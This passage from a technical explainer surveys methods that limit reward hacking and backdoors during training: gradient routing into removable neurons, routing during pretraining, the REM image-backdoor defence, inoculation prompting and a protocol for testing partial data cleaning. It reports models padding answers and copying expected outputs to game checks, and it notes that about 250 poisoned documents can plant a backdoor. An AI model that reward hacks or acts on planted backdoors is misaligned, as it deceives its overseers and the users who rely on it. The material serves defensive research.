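The first reason can't explain the results with fixed transcripts, or with the toy tasks where the policy kept producing undetected hacks throughout training. To test the second, Ward and colleagues trained the removable neurons on marked hacks beforehand, then froze them. This worked less well than routing, so the second reason probably isn't the whole explanation. Their evidence for absorption is weak.

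Routing can also fail. In one version of the sorting task, the policy hacked on every problem, so there were no honest attempts to learn from, and a penalty led to slightly better sorting than routing did. Useful skills can also end up in the removable neurons and are then lost when those neurons are removed. Without updates that trained the model with those neurons switched off, performance fell to nearly zero in two of the six toy tasks.

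What the removable neurons learn from the detected hacks may also not apply to the missed ones. In an addition task, the detector caught answers padded with "indeed" and missed those padded with three similar words. When the researchers reversed this, so that the detector caught the three words and missed "indeed", the model trained with routing hacked about 60% of the time. Ward and colleagues didn't test routing with a language model judge in reinforcement learning.

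### Related methods for pretraining and image models

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) applies the same idea to pretraining. When a classifier confidently marks text as unwanted, that text updates only the removable parameters. When it confidently passes text, the model trains on that text with the removable parameters switched off. When the classifier is uncertain, the text updates all the parameters.

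Researchers compared routing with ordinary filtering on a model with 64 million parameters, trying to remove Spanish from a collection of children's stories in English and Spanish. Filtering quickly became less effective once the detector missed even a few Spanish stories. Routing removed more Spanish at every nonzero miss rate, but it left the model worse at English than filtering did.

In a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, routing removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. Routing slowed the learning of other subjects by 6%. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of biology text after either routing or strict filtering, but 13 million after RMU, a method that removes knowledge from a model after training.

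As models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, less of the missed text's content leaked into the permanent parameters. Missed text also updated mainly the removable parameters, which is better evidence for absorption than Ward and colleagues found. Today's leading models are far larger, so the trend may not hold for them.

The REM method of Schoepf and colleagues works on a trained image classifier. It first weakens what the network learned from the detected flaws, then adds neurons and trains on all the data again. During this training, the detected flawed images all take the same path through the new neurons, while every other image takes a random path. The shared path learns the flawed pattern, and the developer then deletes the new neurons.

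In a backdoor test where the developer had found half the poisoned images, the original network at first gave the attacker's label to 99% of them. By the end, with the new neurons switched off, it did so for about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. The shared path may explain only a small part of REM's success, because removing it lowered average accuracy on images with several kinds of flaw only from 81% to 77%.

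### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

With inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, such as "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". The finished model runs without the instruction. If the instruction already leads the model to hack, training should have less effect on how the model behaves without it. The developer doesn't have to mark individual hacks, but must know which behaviour to name.

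In Ward and colleagues' arithmetic task, inoculation prompting reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer problems than it did with routing. When only half the problems allowed hacking, the two methods worked equally well. The researchers also gave new programming problems to models trained on the original task. After inoculation prompting, the models copied the expected answers into 23% of their solutions, compared with 8.8% before reinforcement learning and 7.6% after routing.

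Recontextualization uses such an instruction only when updating the model's parameters. The model writes its attempts under the ordinary prompt, so the instruction can't make hacks more common in the training data. Azarbal and colleagues did the reverse in their experiment, using the encouraging prompt only while the model wrote its solutions.

Both methods tie the behaviour to a particular instruction, so a similar instruction from a user might bring it back, much as coding prompts brought out misbehaviour in the models trained on insecure code.

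### Testing the cleaning before relying on it

To find out whether a cleaning method helps, a developer can train three models from the same starting point, one with no cleaning, one with partial cleaning and one with full cleaning. All three should use the same subset of the data and the same number of training steps. Full cleaning is practical when the subset is small enough for people to check every example, or in environments with planted loopholes, where software records each hack. A fourth model, trained on the subset with as many examples removed at random as the detector marked, would show how much of any drop in performance comes from having less data.

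One run per model isn't enough, because results can vary between runs. Without a detector, hacking took over in only six of ten runs on Wong and colleagues' easiest problems.

The developer should measure the results with a detector that wasn't used in the cleaning and have people read a random sample of each model's own answers. About 400 answers per model are usually enough to distinguish a 10% hacking rate from a 5% one, but they don't account for differences between training runs. Counting each kind of flaw separately shows whether one has replaced another.

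| Result of partial cleaning | What to try next |
|---|---|
| Worse than no cleaning, and random deletion does similar damage | Review or repair marked examples instead of deleting them |
| Worse than no cleaning, but random deletion does little damage | Look for missed flaws that the deleted examples had been offsetting |
| No better than no cleaning, although full cleaning helps | Improve the detector or use routing |
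| Better according to the original detector, but not the independent one | Repair the source of the missed flaws or use routing |

A small trial can make partial cleaning look safer than it is. Removing 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents leaves 250, which can be enough to create a backdoor, as in the earlier example. A random tenth of the dataset would contain only about 250 poisoned documents before cleaning and 25 after, so the backdoor would probably fail in the trial but work in the full training run. The developer can correct for this by adding enough flaws to the subset that as many remain after cleaning as would remain in the full dataset.
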